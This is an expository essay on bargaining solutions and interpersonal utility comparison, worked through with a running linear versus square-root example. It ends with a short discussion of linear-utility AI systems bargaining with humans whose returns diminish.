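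Giving one of the players a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility is also enough to block Shapley's proof. Emilio Calvo and Hans Peters studied bargaining between such "cardinal" players and ordinal ones in 2005. If the first player is cardinal, its utility is fixed once disagreement is set to 0 and its best outcome to 1, so x can no longer be replaced by x² as in Shapley's proof. The second player's utility can still take any shape, so we can choose it to make the frontier x + y = 1 in every problem. An efficient rule that respects both kinds of utility must therefore give the cardinal player the same fraction of its largest possible gain in every problem.

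If that fraction is one half and the linear agent is the cardinal player, the running example ends in a 50–50 split. If the square-root agent is the cardinal player, it gets a utility of 5 out of 10, which takes only 25 units. Symmetry can't justify one half, or any other fraction, because the rule uses different information about the two players.

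## Finding a common unit outside the utilities

Luce and Raiffa saw no "outside thing" that could relate two people's units of utility, and many economists doubted that one could exist. Harsanyi names Lionel Robbins as a very influential opponent of interpersonal comparison. In 1932 Robbins argued that no observation could show whether one person's satisfaction was greater than another's, so anyone who compares them adds a value judgment to the facts. Money is the most practical candidate for a common measure because people already trade it for other things.

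### Side payments

An agent's utility is quasilinear if every extra dollar adds the same amount to it, regardless of how much money the agent has or what else it gets. *Additive rules for the quasi-linear bargaining problem* writes this utility as u(x) + t, where x is the decision and t is the money the agent receives or pays. The agent's utility from the decision, u(x), is then the amount it would pay for that decision.

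In the running example, suppose the linear agent would pay $x for x units and the square-root agent would pay $10√y for y units. Their total utility from the resource, measured in dollars, is largest when the linear agent gets 75 units and the square-root agent gets 25, which gives $75 + $50 = $125. Payments between the agents can divide this total in any way, so the frontier becomes a straight line from (125, 0) to (0, 125).

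The Nash solution is the midpoint of this line, because two numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is also the midpoint, because each agent's largest possible gain is the same, $125. Both solutions therefore divide the surplus equally, giving each agent $62.50. To reach this division, the linear agent takes 75 units and pays the other $12.50.

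| What the square-root agent would pay for all 100 units | Split (linear–square-root) | Payment | Gain for each agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 99.75–0.25 | linear agent pays $49.63 | $50.13 |
| $100 | 75–25 | linear agent pays $12.50 | $62.50 |
| $1,000 | 0–100 | square-root agent pays $500 | $500 |

The utilitarian solution gave these same splits for √y, 10√y and 100√y. The three functions described the same agent when there was no money, but with money they describe agents who would pay different amounts, so an observer can tell them apart.

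*The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* uses this point to defend comparing utilities. Alice and Bob divide 100 tokens, which Alice can exchange for a cent each and Bob for $10 million each. Without side payments, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions give each 50 tokens, which wastes almost half a billion dollars. With side payments, Bob takes all the tokens and pays Alice about $500 million. A second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, can reveal who values an item more, because bidders do best by bidding what the item is worth to them.

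One commenter on the post objected that giving Alice half the money ignores how little the tokens are worth if she holds them. Another thought she should expect no more than $1, her maximum without side payments. The reply was that Bob can't collect anything without her consent, so they contribute equally to the surplus. Comparing values in money therefore shows who should hold the tokens, but a further argument is needed to justify dividing the proceeds equally.

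### The cooperative-competitive value

A bargaining problem takes the disagreement point as given, but in many conflicts each side can choose what to do if talks fail. The cooperative-competitive value, or CoCo value, covers such games between two players and assumes they can make side payments in a good that both value linearly.

*Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) illustrates it with two hot-dog vendors. There are 80 customers at the airport and 200 at the beach. Vendor 1 earns $3 per customer and vendor 2 earns $1. If they choose the same place, they share its customers equally. The table lists vendor 1's profit first.

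| | Vendor 2 at the airport | Vendor 2 at the beach |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor 1 at the airport | $120, $40 | $240, $200 |
| Vendor 1 at the beach | $600, $80 | $300, $100 |

Without an agreement, both go to the beach and earn $400 in total. To find the CoCo value, we split the game into two parts. In the cooperative part, each vendor gets half of the total profit in every cell. Their shares are largest, at $340 each, when vendor 1 goes to the beach and vendor 2 goes to the airport.

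In the competitive part, vendor 1 gets half the difference between the two profits and vendor 2 loses the same amount. Vendor 1 does better at the beach whatever vendor 2 does, and vendor 2 then loses least by going there too. That gives vendor 1 $100 and vendor 2 −$100. Adding the two parts gives vendor 1 $440 and vendor 2 $240, so vendor 1 works the beach alone and pays vendor 2 $160. Without side payments, the Nash solution would be a coin toss over who gets the beach, with expected profits of only $420 and $140.

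The method works only if the profits are in the same unit. If someone wrote vendor 2's profits in quarters instead of dollars, the largest total would be 240 + 800, and the rule would send vendor 2 to the beach and vendor 1 to the airport, which would reduce joint profit by $240. The unit also determines which threats are useful. A threat that would cost its maker $10 and the opponent $50 can improve the maker's position, because the competitive part subtracts one loss from the other.

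One of the five axioms behind the CoCo value makes the comparison between players explicit. It requires that if one player's payoff is larger than the other's in every cell, that player's value must also be larger. Kalai and Kalai limit the solution to risk-neutral players who can make binding agreements. Within those limits, they find in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (2013) that the major solutions for bargaining with threats, including those of Nash, Harsanyi, Raiffa and Selten, coincide.

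Rachmilevitch has since adapted the idea to bargaining without a common unit. *A coco theory for cooperative bargaining* (2025) splits bargaining solutions into similar parts and shows that the Nash solution is the only scale-invariant solution that satisfies the resulting axiom.

### When a dollar matters more to one side

A dollar usually benefits a poor person more than a rich one. Suppose the square-root agent is poor and each dollar adds five times as much to its well-being as to the linear agent's. Dividing the $125 surplus equally then gives the square-root agent five times the benefit. An arbitrator who wanted to equalize the benefits would give it only $20.83, while one who wanted the largest total benefit would give it all $125. So people who agree that dollars don't measure benefit may still disagree about whether the square-root agent should get more or less than half.

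A defender of the equal split can reply that it does not depend on dollars measuring benefit. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions are scale-invariant, so they still give each agent $62.50 when the square-root agent's utility is multiplied by five. Both agents accept the deal because each prefers it to no deal, regardless of how much the other benefits from a dollar.

That reply is much weaker when an agent can't afford to pay. Suppose the square-root agent values all 100 units at $1,000 but has only $20. The Nash solution then gives it 40.9 units in return for the $20, and the total value is $698 instead of $1,000. Without any money the agent would get 33.3 units, and with at least $500 it would get all 100. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* avoids the problem by using tokens that Bob can turn into cash, so he can pay as much as he is willing to.

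Poverty can also make utility nonlinear in money. Someone with $100 can't offer more than that for a medicine, but might refuse to sell the same medicine for $5,000. The $100 limit reflects how little money the person has, and neither figure is the single dollar value that the method requires.

### Imagining being someone else

Harsanyi instead used judgments about whose situation one would rather be in, such as preferring to be Ann with a small house over being Ben with a large one. Philosophers call these extended preferences, because they extend over people as well as outcomes.

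Extended preferences can give an exchange rate because an observer can have preferences over lotteries of this kind. If those preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, a single utility function represents them. When the observer imagines being one of the agents, it must adopt that agent's attitude to risk. Its utility is therefore a + bx from being the linear agent with x units, and c + d√y from being the square-root agent with y units, so one point of √y is worth d/b points of x. Binmore (2007), in *The Origins of Fair Play*, credits Harsanyi with showing in 1977 that, under mild conditions, an exchange rate between two people's units can summarize such preferences.

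Suppose an observer is indifferent between being either agent with nothing, and also between being either agent with all 100 units. Ten points of √y are then worth 100 points of x, so each point of √y is worth 10 points of x. The utilitarian solution gives the square-root agent 25 units, and the egalitarian solution gives it 38.2. Now suppose another observer agrees about having nothing but thinks that being the square-root agent with 100 units is only as good as being the linear agent with 50. Each point of √y is then worth 5 points of x, so the utilitarian solution gives the square-root agent 6.25 units and the egalitarian solution gives it 61.

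To settle a dispute, the observers would have to agree on their comparisons. Harsanyi thought this was possible in principle because the same psychological laws apply to everyone. He represented those laws by a function V(A, R), where A is a person's position, including the resources available, and R lists the characteristics that explain that person's tastes, such as genetic make-up and education. Observers who knew V would make the same comparisons, but real observers disagree because they estimate it poorly.

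But laws that only predict choices can't supply the unit, because multiplying V by ten for everyone with Ann's characteristics would leave the predictions unchanged. Harsanyi's argument therefore works only if V also describes something more, such as how much satisfaction people feel, which Robbins said nobody could compare. An observer might also prefer Ann's life to Ben's because of the observer's own values, even if Ben benefits more from his life than Ann does from hers.

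Adler (2014), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons*, argues that Harsanyi's proposal has several flaws and substantially revises it, but keeps the basic idea. Gandjour (2024), in *Perspectives on interpersonal utility comparisons*, concludes instead that neither Harsanyi's model nor its recent successors make it possible to compare the strength of different people's preferences.

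Harsanyi himself accepted that some comparisons might be impossible. If people claim to love an esoteric form of abstract art that leaves an observer cold, the observer may have no way to tell whether they really enjoy it or are deceiving themselves. He thought that few moral or political decisions depended on such cases. (Comparisons between humans and AI systems, which a later section takes up, may be much harder.)

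### How a shared standard could evolve

In *A Utilitarian Theory of Political Legitimacy*, Binmore proposes that social evolution tends to give everyone in a society the same extended preferences, which he calls empathetic preferences. This would explain why people might share a standard for comparing utilities without having to discover the correct one.

*Justice as a Natural Phenomenon* (2006) gives a possible history. Early humans shared food within families, and evolution led them to weigh relatives' welfare by how closely they were related. A full cousin's welfare would count one eighth as much as one's own, since a cousin has a one-in-eight chance of sharing any particular gene. People later extended this system to strangers by treating them as relatives of some degree. That degree was a social convention, so it could change.

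In Binmore's account, a fair deal gives two people gains in proportion to their socially assigned weights, so it is an egalitarian solution in rescaled units. He expects the weights to shift, as long as the situation stays the same, until the fair deal coincides with the Nash solution. He argues that an outside authority able to enforce agreements would lead to utilitarian norms rather than egalitarian ones, but that early humans had no such authority.

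For the running example, this predicts that one point of √y will come to count as 11.55 points of x, the rate found in the Nash solution. Fairness norms then give the agents the same shares as bargaining would, but the shares can differ when circumstances change. If the amount to divide suddenly rises to 400 units and people keep the old rate, the egalitarian solution gives the square-root agent 226 units, compared with 133 under the Nash solution. Over time the rate would rise to 23.1, and the two solutions would again give the same shares.

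Seabright (2006), in *The evolution of fairness norms*, doubts Binmore's account of how fairness evolved. Because Binmore assumes that people care only about themselves, his account requires that hunter-gatherers watched each other closely enough to punish cheats reliably. Seabright argues that a sense of justice would have given nobody an advantage in such a society, which makes it hard to explain why one evolved.

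Even if Binmore is right about the history, his account explains why people agree on a rate but doesn't show that the rate measures benefit. If the weights adapt to the Nash solution, they also reflect any inequality in the disagreement point. An arbitrator who wanted to correct that inequality would need a rate from another source.

### Virtual commodities

Caradonna and Raines generalize money's role as a common measure in quasilinear utility. Their measure doesn't need to be a physical good, and finding it doesn't require judging what it would be like to be someone else.

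They define a virtual commodity as a family of changes, φₜ, one for each amount t. Applying φₜ to an outcome x adds t units of the commodity. Adding zero units must leave x unchanged, and adding t units and then s units must have the same effect as adding t + s units at once. The commodity is a unit for a utility function u if

u(φₜ(x)) = u(x) + t

whenever the change is feasible. Several people's utilities are comparable if the same commodity is a unit for all of them.

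In the quasilinear case, φₜ can give each agent t more dollars. If the linear agent has m₁ dollars and the square-root agent has m₂, their utilities are x + m₁ and 10√y + m₂. Giving each agent t dollars raises both utilities by t, so the dollar is a common unit.

Another virtual commodity gives the linear agent a dollar and the square-root agent ten cents for each unit added. This commodity is also a common unit, but for the utilities x + m₁ and 100√y + 10m₂, which represent the same preferences as before. Their sum weights a dollar for the square-root agent ten times as much as a dollar for the linear agent. So the definition allows both the view that dollars count equally and the view that they count more for the poor.

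The definition excludes some comparisons. If two people rank all outcomes in the same way, their utilities can share a unit only if they differ by a constant. No commodity can be a common unit at an outcome from which no change would benefit everyone, because adding more of the commodity has to make everyone better off. In the running example, the outcomes must therefore include some in which part of the resource goes unused.

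Measuring utility in money doesn't guarantee a common unit when utility isn't quasilinear. In one example from Caradonna and Raines, three households buy two goods, and a planner chooses which good to tax to raise a given revenue. Adding up the households' utilities in dollars at fixed reference prices favors taxing the second good, but those dollar measures share no common unit. Their logarithms do share one, which is a proportional increase in everything a household consumes, and adding up the logarithms favors taxing the first good.

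Caradonna and Raines show that once utilities share a unit, a planner who compares only differences in utility and otherwise satisfies Arrow's conditions for social choice must rank outcomes by the sum of utilities. Those conditions include treating people alike and never preferring an outcome to one that is at least as good for everyone and better for someone.

### Three sums for the same preferences

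They show that, for preferences over lotteries, Harsanyi's weighted sum of utilities, relative utilitarianism and the Nash welfare function, which multiplies people's gains, are each a sum of comparable utilities. The three differ in the virtual commodity that supplies the unit.

For Harsanyi's sum, adding the commodity means moving a fixed amount of probability from some outcomes to others that everyone prefers on balance. Each person's weight depends on how much they gain from this shift. If the probability moves from an outcome everyone considers worst to one everyone considers best, everyone's utility range has the same length, and the result is relative utilitarianism.

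For the Nash function, adding the commodity raises the probability of every outcome except the worst by the same percentage. If the worst outcome has utility 0, each person's expected utility rises by that percentage, so the logarithm of that utility rises by the same amount for everyone. Adding these logarithms ranks outcomes the same way as multiplying the utilities.

The same construction works in the running example, with disagreement as the worst outcome. The agents don't share a best outcome, but a coin toss for all 100 units can be used instead, because it gives each agent an expected gain of half its largest possible gain.

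| What adding the commodity does | Comparable utilities | Split with the largest sum |
|---|---|---|
| Moves probability from disagreement to the coin toss | x and 10√y | 75–25 |
| Moves probability from disagreement to a 75–25 split | x and 15√y | 43.8–56.2 |
| Raises the probability of everything except disagreement by a fixed percentage | log x and log √y | 66.7–33.3 |

In the first row, one percentage point of probability adds 0.5 to x and 0.05 to √y, so one unit of √y must count as ten units of x. This gives the relative utilitarian solution. In the second row, the gains are 0.75 and 0.05, so the rate is 15 to 1. The third row gives the Nash solution.

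Caradonna and Raines prove that, if preferences are varied enough, the only common units are those that move fixed amounts of probability, those that change it by percentages, and mixtures of the two. This answers part of the complaint that it is arbitrary to add up von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, since most other ways of representing the same preferences numerically have no common unit.

But the theorem doesn't determine which of the remaining units to use, and the table shows how much depends on that choice. The square-root agent would argue for the second row and the linear agent for the first, and each could cite a unit that meets the definition. Caradonna and Raines leave the choice to further economic or normative considerations, while other proposals set the unit using the statistical spread of each agent's own utilities.

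## Normalizing utilities and adding them

When no outside unit is available, an arbitrator can build one from the agents' own utility functions by treating some measure of their spread as equal. Range normalization equalizes the distance between each agent's worst and best outcomes, and variance normalization equalizes the standard deviation. Both methods then add the rescaled utilities. Adding is less arbitrary than the choice of unit, because two results show that agents who share an efficient and consistent compromise maximize a weighted sum of their utilities.

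### Why a shared compromise is a weighted sum

John Harsanyi proved the first result in 1955. Suppose an arbitrator's preferences over lotteries satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, and the arbitrator finds one lottery at least as good as another whenever every agent does. Then the arbitrator's utility function is a weighted sum of the agents' utilities with nonnegative weights, λ₁u₁ + λ₂u₂, plus a constant.

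This is because the arbitrator must be indifferent between two lotteries whenever both agents are. The arbitrator's utility therefore depends only on the two agents' utilities. In the running example, a coin toss for all 100 units gives the agents expected utilities of (50, 5), and the arbitrator must value it halfway between (100, 0) and (0, 10). A function that averages this way for every lottery is linear. A negative weight would make the arbitrator want an agent to lose even when nobody else gained.

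The theorem doesn't determine the weights, and different agents could choose different ones. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, shows that this can make the outcome inefficient. He studies agents in distant parts of the universe who cannot communicate, but who each treat their own choice as evidence of what similar agents will choose. Each agent acts separately, and each agent's utility is the sum of what all the agents contribute to it. When the agents' options have smooth frontiers, the overall outcome is efficient only if they all maximize the same weighted sum of utilities.

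Suppose there are two places with 100 units each, and the linear utility x and the square-root utility √y each add up across places. In one place, an agent values a point of √y at 10 points of x and chooses a 75–25 split. In the other, an agent values it at 16 points and chooses 36–64. Together they produce 111 points of linear utility and 5 + 8 = 13 points of square-root utility. If both had used a rate of 13, each would have chosen 57.75–42.25, for totals of 115.5 and 13. The different weights waste 4.5 points of linear utility because one agent stops when gaining another point of √y means giving up 10 points of x, while the other continues until it means giving up 16.

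So the agents need a single pair of weights, and to normalize their utilities is to choose that pair.

### Range normalization

Range normalization replaces each utility u with

(u − worst) / (best − worst)

so that every agent's utility runs from 0 to 1. In the running example, the sum to maximize is x/100 + √y/10. One more unit for the square-root agent costs the linear agent 1/100 and adds 1/(20√y). These are equal when √y = 5, so the square-root agent gets 25 units.

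*Relative Utilitarianism* (Dhillon and Mertens, 1999) derives the sum of utilities normalized in this way from weakened versions of Arrow's axioms for social choice. One of Arrow's axioms requires society's ranking of two options to depend only on how individuals rank those two. Dhillon and Mertens mainly remove the part of this axiom that keeps strength of preference from counting. Other options must then matter, because one can measure how strongly someone prefers tea to coffee only by comparing both with something else.

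Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, interpret the weights as exchange rates between shifts of probability from each agent's worst outcome to its best. Relative utilitarianism sets every such rate at one to one. Each agent can therefore change the total by at most 1, which is the simplest argument that range normalization gives agents an equal say.

The result depends on which outcomes count as best and worst. Suppose the linear agent could instead carry out a project worth 150 units to it that would leave nothing for the other agent. The sum is now x/150 + √y/10, and the square-root agent's share rises from 25 units to 56.25. The linear agent loses 31.25 units because the project is available, even though it isn't chosen.

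The choice of zero matters too. Suppose a law requires any agreement to give each agent at least 20 units, while disagreement still gives them nothing. If the scale runs from disagreement to the best permitted agreement, the square-root agent gets 20 units. If it runs from the worst permitted agreement to the best, that agent gets 45. (A range can also be infinite, which a later section takes up.)

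### Variance normalization

A range depends only on two outcomes and ignores everything between them. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, tentatively favor dividing each utility function by its standard deviation σ, so that the group maximizes

u₁/σ₁ + u₂/σ₂

Calculating a standard deviation requires a probability for each option. If all splits of the 100 units are equally likely, the standard deviation is 28.87 for x and 2.357 for √y. One point of √y then counts as much as 12.25 points of x, and the square-root agent gets 37.5 units.

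MacAskill and colleagues give two arguments that this method gives agents an equal say. The first is geometric. An agent's utilities for n options are the coordinates of a point in n-dimensional space. Agents who are indifferent between all the options have no influence on the choice, and their points form a straight line. An agent's distance from that line measures its influence and is proportional to the standard deviation of the agent's utilities. For example, an agent with utilities of −4 and 1 for two options is five times as far from the line as an agent with utilities of 3 and 4, so the method divides the first agent's utilities by a number five times as large.

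This argument assumes ordinary straight-line distance. If distance is instead the largest difference in any one coordinate, equal distance leads to range normalization. If distance is the sum of the differences, equal distance leads to equalizing the average distance from the median. MacAskill and colleagues find straight-line distance the most natural because it treats all directions alike, but admit this choice isn't clearly correct.

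The second argument is based on voting power. Suppose an agent's weight rises slightly while nobody knows what the others want. The chance that this changes the decision from option B to option A is proportional to the agent's utility difference between them. If the decision changes, the agent gains that same difference, so its expected benefit is proportional to the difference squared. Averaged over all pairs of options, the squared difference is twice the variance of the agent's utilities, so equal variances give every agent the same expected benefit from a little extra weight. If only the chance of changing the decision matters, the quantity to equalize is the average absolute utility difference between two options.

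The table applies these methods to the running example, with all splits equally likely.

| What is equal for both agents | Points of x per point of √y | Square-root agent's units |
|---|---|---|
| Mean minus worst | 7.5 | 14.1 |
| Range | 10 | 25 |
| Standard deviation | 12.2 | 37.5 |
| Average difference between two options | 12.5 | 39.1 |
| Average distance from the median | 12.8 | 41.0 |
| Best minus mean | 15 | 56.3 |

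Amartya Sen suggested the rule in the first row, and Andrew Sepielli the rule in the last, to show that range normalization is arbitrary. MacAskill and colleagues reject both because, under either rule, reversing an agent's preferences changes the agent's weight. For example, the square-root agent's mean utility is 6.67 out of 10, so the mean is twice as far from the worst outcome as from the best. Reversing the agent's preferences would swap these distances.

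The three middle methods that use the whole distribution differ by only a few units here. Variance normalization is the only one that both arguments support. But Stuart Armstrong writes in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* that he, MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord found no method that was clearly better in every way.

### Which options count, and how likely they are

Changing the probabilities changes the answer under variance normalization, even if the agents can still choose any split.

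| Distribution used to set the scale | Square-root agent's units |
|---|---|
| All splits equally likely | 37.5 |
| Only 100–0 and 0–100, equally likely | 25 |
| Square-root agent's amount uniform between 0 and 50 | 18.75 |
| Square-root agent's amount uniform between 50 and 100 | 73.6 |
| Square-root agent's amount uniform between 40 and 60 | 49.7 |

In the last row, the rule selects almost exactly the middle of the distribution. This happens whenever the likely options lie close together on a smooth frontier. The ratio of the standard deviations is then nearly the slope of the frontier around those options, so weights in that ratio select a point in the same part of the frontier. If the probabilities describe what the agents expect to agree on, variance normalization therefore selects roughly the outcome they already expect.

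Adding copies of an option also changes the variance. If half of the proposals are copies of one that gives the square-root agent everything, and the rest are spread evenly over all splits, that agent's share rises from 37.5 units to 46.9. Armstrong finds that copies affect every method he considers except range normalization. The variance can also depend on whether the list of possible situations distinguishes cases that all the agents regard as identical, such as proposals written in different colors of ink. He considers this a serious problem because one can't leave irrelevant details out of the description.

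MacAskill and colleagues avoid some of this dependence by normalizing across all the decisions that might arise, weighted by their probabilities before any evidence comes in. They call this "broad" normalization, as opposed to "narrow" normalization, which treats each decision separately. Narrow methods can produce cycles. With only two equally weighted options, they give everyone who has a preference the same utility difference, so adding utilities amounts to majority voting. Three people with the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB would then choose A over B, B over C, and C over A.

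Broad methods also reflect how much each agent has at stake. In the earlier medicine example, a dose could cure one agent's headache or save the other's sight. If the scale covers everything that might happen in each agent's life, losing sight spans much more of the scale than having a headache, so the dose goes to the agent who would otherwise go blind. This assumes the two lives have equal ranges or variances of utility, which someone with unusually strong feelings might dispute.

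But an arbitrator would rarely know where a proposed deal falls among all the options an agent might ever face. MacAskill and colleagues accept this because they want to define the correct choice, even if nobody can easily calculate it. Their method also requires everyone to share one probability distribution. They argue that any method of combining people's preferences has this problem, since a group can't be both coherent and responsive to unanimous preferences if its members disagree about probabilities.

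### Peitler's argument against the coin toss

Peitler objects to strictly preferring a coin toss to both of its results, and his defense of range normalization builds on this objection. Under von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, the toss is worth only the average of its two results. Suppose the only efficient deals give the agents utilities of (1, 0.4) or (0.4, 1). Without lotteries, the Nash solution is indifferent between them, since the product of the agents' utilities is 0.4 in both. With lotteries, it selects only the coin toss, which gives each agent an expected utility of 0.7, for a product of 0.49. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution also selects only the coin toss.

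Two axioms rule this out, in a setting where a solution may select several deals at once:

- No benefit of randomization: a deal selected when lotteries are unavailable is still selected when they become available.
- Convexity: if two deals are both selected and lotteries are available, every lottery between them is also selected.

Peitler adds efficiency, scale invariance, symmetry and a weak form of independence of irrelevant alternatives. The last axiom applies only when removing options leaves each agent's best outcome as good as before. The relative utilitarian solution is the only one that satisfies all six axioms, while the Nash solution satisfies all but no benefit of randomization.

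The proof compares a problem with a simpler one. In the running example, with both utilities rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the largest total is 0.75 + 0.5 = 1.25, at the 75–25 split. In the simpler problem, the only efficient deals are (1, 0.25) and (0.25, 1), and symmetry requires selecting both. The two lottery axioms then require selecting every lottery between them. These lotteries form the line where the utilities add up to 1.25. The running example fits inside the simpler problem and touches this line only at the 75–25 split. Removing the options that are not in the running example leaves each agent's best outcome at 1, so the 75–25 split must be the solution.

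One objection is that when two people want the same item, tossing a coin is fairer than giving it to one of them. Peitler replies that the coin toss appeals to us partly for reasons the theory sets aside. People may enjoy being treated alike in public, a coin can break a tie, and it can prevent a biased arbitrator from choosing a favorite. To exclude these reasons, he imagines an unbiased arbitrator, agents who care only about the result, and a randomizing device that destroys the item with probability c. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions prescribe using the device for any c below 1, even if there is a 99% chance that nobody gets the item. The relative utilitarian solution never prescribes using it when c is above 0.

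The example is a good argument against using the device however high the risk, but someone could accept a 1% risk of destroying the item to give both people a chance and still refuse a 99% risk. Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that such a chance has value in itself, and that a group's preferences should therefore violate von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions.

Relative utilitarianism also lets small differences in total utility determine the whole outcome. If two people each value an item at 1, giving it to either of them produces the same total. Suppose that giving it to the first person would also allow a consolation prize worth 0.01 to the second. The total is then 1.01, so the first person gets the item for certain. A coin toss between the two allocations would give them nearly equal expected utilities, 0.5 and 0.505, but it is rejected because its total is only 1.005.

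Peitler's argument is also more relevant to an arbitrator who can impose a decision than to agents who must both consent, because the second person has little reason to give up the item for a prize worth 0.01. And Peitler's arbitrator is consistent only within a single bargaining problem. When the linear agent's project becomes available, the arbitrator's preferences between the original splits change. Peitler accepts this, since he doesn't require the arbitrator to have the same preferences in every problem.

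He also designs a game that leads players to the relative utilitarian solution even if the arbitrator doesn't know their utilities, although the players must know one another's. Each player proposes a deal and states how good it is for each player on a scale from 0 to 1. If there are two different proposals, the one with the higher stated total is tested. Each player in turn can accept the deal or take a lottery for their best outcome, with the number the proposer stated for them as the probability of winning. If the proposer has exaggerated the total, at least one player does better by rejecting the deal.

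### When the largest sum leaves someone worse off

Peitler considers only deals that leave nobody worse off than they would be without a deal. Variance normalization doesn't have this restriction, and Treutlein gives an example in which it harms one player. In the example, each player has a selfish action and an alternative, and both act selfishly if there is no deal.

| Who takes the alternative action | Player 1's utility | Player 2's utility | Sum |
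|---|---|---|---|
| Neither (no deal) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Player 2 only | −3 | −1 | −4 |
| Player 1 only | −1 | 3 | 2 |
| Both | −4 | 2 | −2 |

If the four outcomes are equally likely, both players' utilities have a variance of 2.5, so normalizing leaves their relative weights unchanged. The sum is largest when only player 1 takes the alternative action. Player 2 then gains 3, but player 1 loses 1 and would do better by refusing to cooperate.

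Treutlein concludes that agents should use a bargaining solution to choose a compromise directly and then derive the weights from that compromise, so everyone still maximizes the same sum. He prefers the Nash solution, partly because agents who can't communicate need a rule that others are likely to arrive at independently. The Nash solution is a plausible candidate because it has simple axioms and a long history. Variance normalization would also require the agents to arrive at the same probability distribution.

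The example does not fully support this conclusion. Player 1 does best with no deal, so no agreement could benefit both players, and Treutlein's own bargaining model excludes such problems. If the players may choose only outcomes that leave neither worse off than no deal, variance normalization also selects no deal.

However, this restriction doesn't ensure that both players gain when a mutually beneficial deal exists. Suppose a fifth outcome gives them utilities of 1 and 0.5, all five outcomes are equally likely, and the players can agree on lotteries.

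| Rule | Player 1's gain | Player 2's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Variance normalization | −1 | 3 |
| Variance normalization, neither may lose | 0 | 1.75 |
| Relative utilitarian, neither may lose | 1 | 0.5 |
| Nash | 0.7 | 0.875 |

With the restriction, variance normalization gives player 2 the entire gain. Requiring a strict gain for player 1 wouldn't help much, because the rule would then favor making that gain as small as possible. Relative utilitarianism selects player 1's favorite deal instead, because it measures each player's range from disagreement to the best acceptable deal. The restriction deals with Treutlein's example, but the Nash solution is still better at giving both players a substantial reason to cooperate.

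### Weighing rival moral theories

Philosophers use the same methods for a person who is uncertain which moral theory is true. MacAskill and colleagues multiply each theory's normalized value for an option by the person's credence (degree of belief) in that theory and add the results.

In their main example against range normalization, Sophie could save her family by lying to a murderer. She has 99% credence in a form of utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1% in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. Range normalization makes the lie as bad on the absolutist theory as forcing ten billion people into lives of agony is on the utilitarian one. Sophie therefore shouldn't lie, even if her credence in the absolutist theory is only 0.000001%. Variance normalization gives the absolutist theory less weight if its options cluster at both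 ends of its scale while most of the utilitarian theory's options lie close together.

A critic could reply that one can be unfair to a person but not to a theory, so theories have no claim to an equal say. This makes the equal-say argument stronger for bargaining agents than for moral theories. Treutlein's objection also matters less for theories, because a theory can't refuse a deal.

*Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) imagines a bargain between representatives of moral theories. Each representative owns a share of the person's resources equal to the person's credence in that theory, and spends that share alone if they don't agree. The Nash solution selects an agreement relative to that outcome, without comparing the theories' units of utility.

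In one of their examples, Jane can donate to a fertility charity, a contraception charity or a malaria charity. Total utilitarianism, which favors creating happy people, values these at 10, −10 and 3 per unit of money. Anti-natalism, which opposes creating people, values them at −10, 10 and 3. If Jane splits her credence equally between the two theories, their representatives agree to give everything to malaria, because separate donations to fertility and contraception would cancel out. Adding range-normalized values gives the same answer. But if Jane has 70% credence in total utilitarianism, adding the values gives everything to fertility, while the Nash solution gives about 34% to fertility and 66% to malaria.

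The bargaining approach can also leave a decision to chance. Suppose someone has 10% credence in a theory that requires pushing a man in front of a trolley to save two people, and 90% credence in a theory that forbids it. The theories' representatives have nothing to trade, so the model used by Kaczmarek and colleagues gives a 10% chance of pushing him. They disagree among themselves about whether this is acceptable. Their alternative is to choose the option the model makes most likely.

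The verdict can also depend on whether someone treats decisions separately or together. In a case from Hilary Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, Jenny must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to homeless people or to efforts to reduce extinction risk. She gives equal credence to two theories that disagree about both choices. The donation matters much more under one theory, and the killing matters much more under the other. If she treats the choices separately, the Nash solution recommends a coin toss for each. If she treats them as a package, it recommends following each theory on the choice that matters more under that theory, so she lets the two people die and funds the reduction of extinction risk. Range normalization has the same problem, since it produces a tie on each choice when they are treated separately. Kaczmarek and colleagues propose that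 a person's options should be all the plans she can decide on now, which would lead Jenny to choose the package.

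## Linear utility against diminishing returns

The square-root agent gains less from each extra unit than from the last, but it always wants more. Another agent might be satisfied after 10 units, or might hardly care whether it gets one million units or two million. When such an agent bargains with a linear one, the bargaining solution used determines which of them benefits from the difference between their utility functions.

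Some writers expect AI systems to have linear utility and humans to have diminishing returns. People soon have more food and housing than they can use, while an AI system built to produce as much of something as possible could use every extra unit of resources. The essay *All About Concave and Convex Agents* notes that money matters more to people who have less of it, and describes humans as mostly having diminishing returns.

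The pairing may not hold, though. The same essay speculates that people's utility becomes linear again once they have met their own needs, because they then care mainly about what happens to others. AI systems may also have diminishing returns, since any agent does its best projects first and good projects run out. Developers may also be able to choose whether an AI's utility is linear. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) argues for training AI systems to take a certain $40 over an even chance of $100 or nothing. An agent whose utility is the square root of its money would take the $40, because √40 is about 6.3 and the gamble's expected utility is 5, while a linear agent would gamble because the expected payout is $50.

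### An agent that can have enough

Suppose the second agent's utility equals the number of units it receives up to some satiation level and stays constant after that. The table shows how many of the 100 units this agent gets when bargaining with the linear agent.

| Satiation level | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Relative utilitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 10 |
| 50 | 50 | 33.3 | 50 |
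| 80 | 50 | 44.4 | 80 |
| 99 | 50 | 49.7 | 99 |

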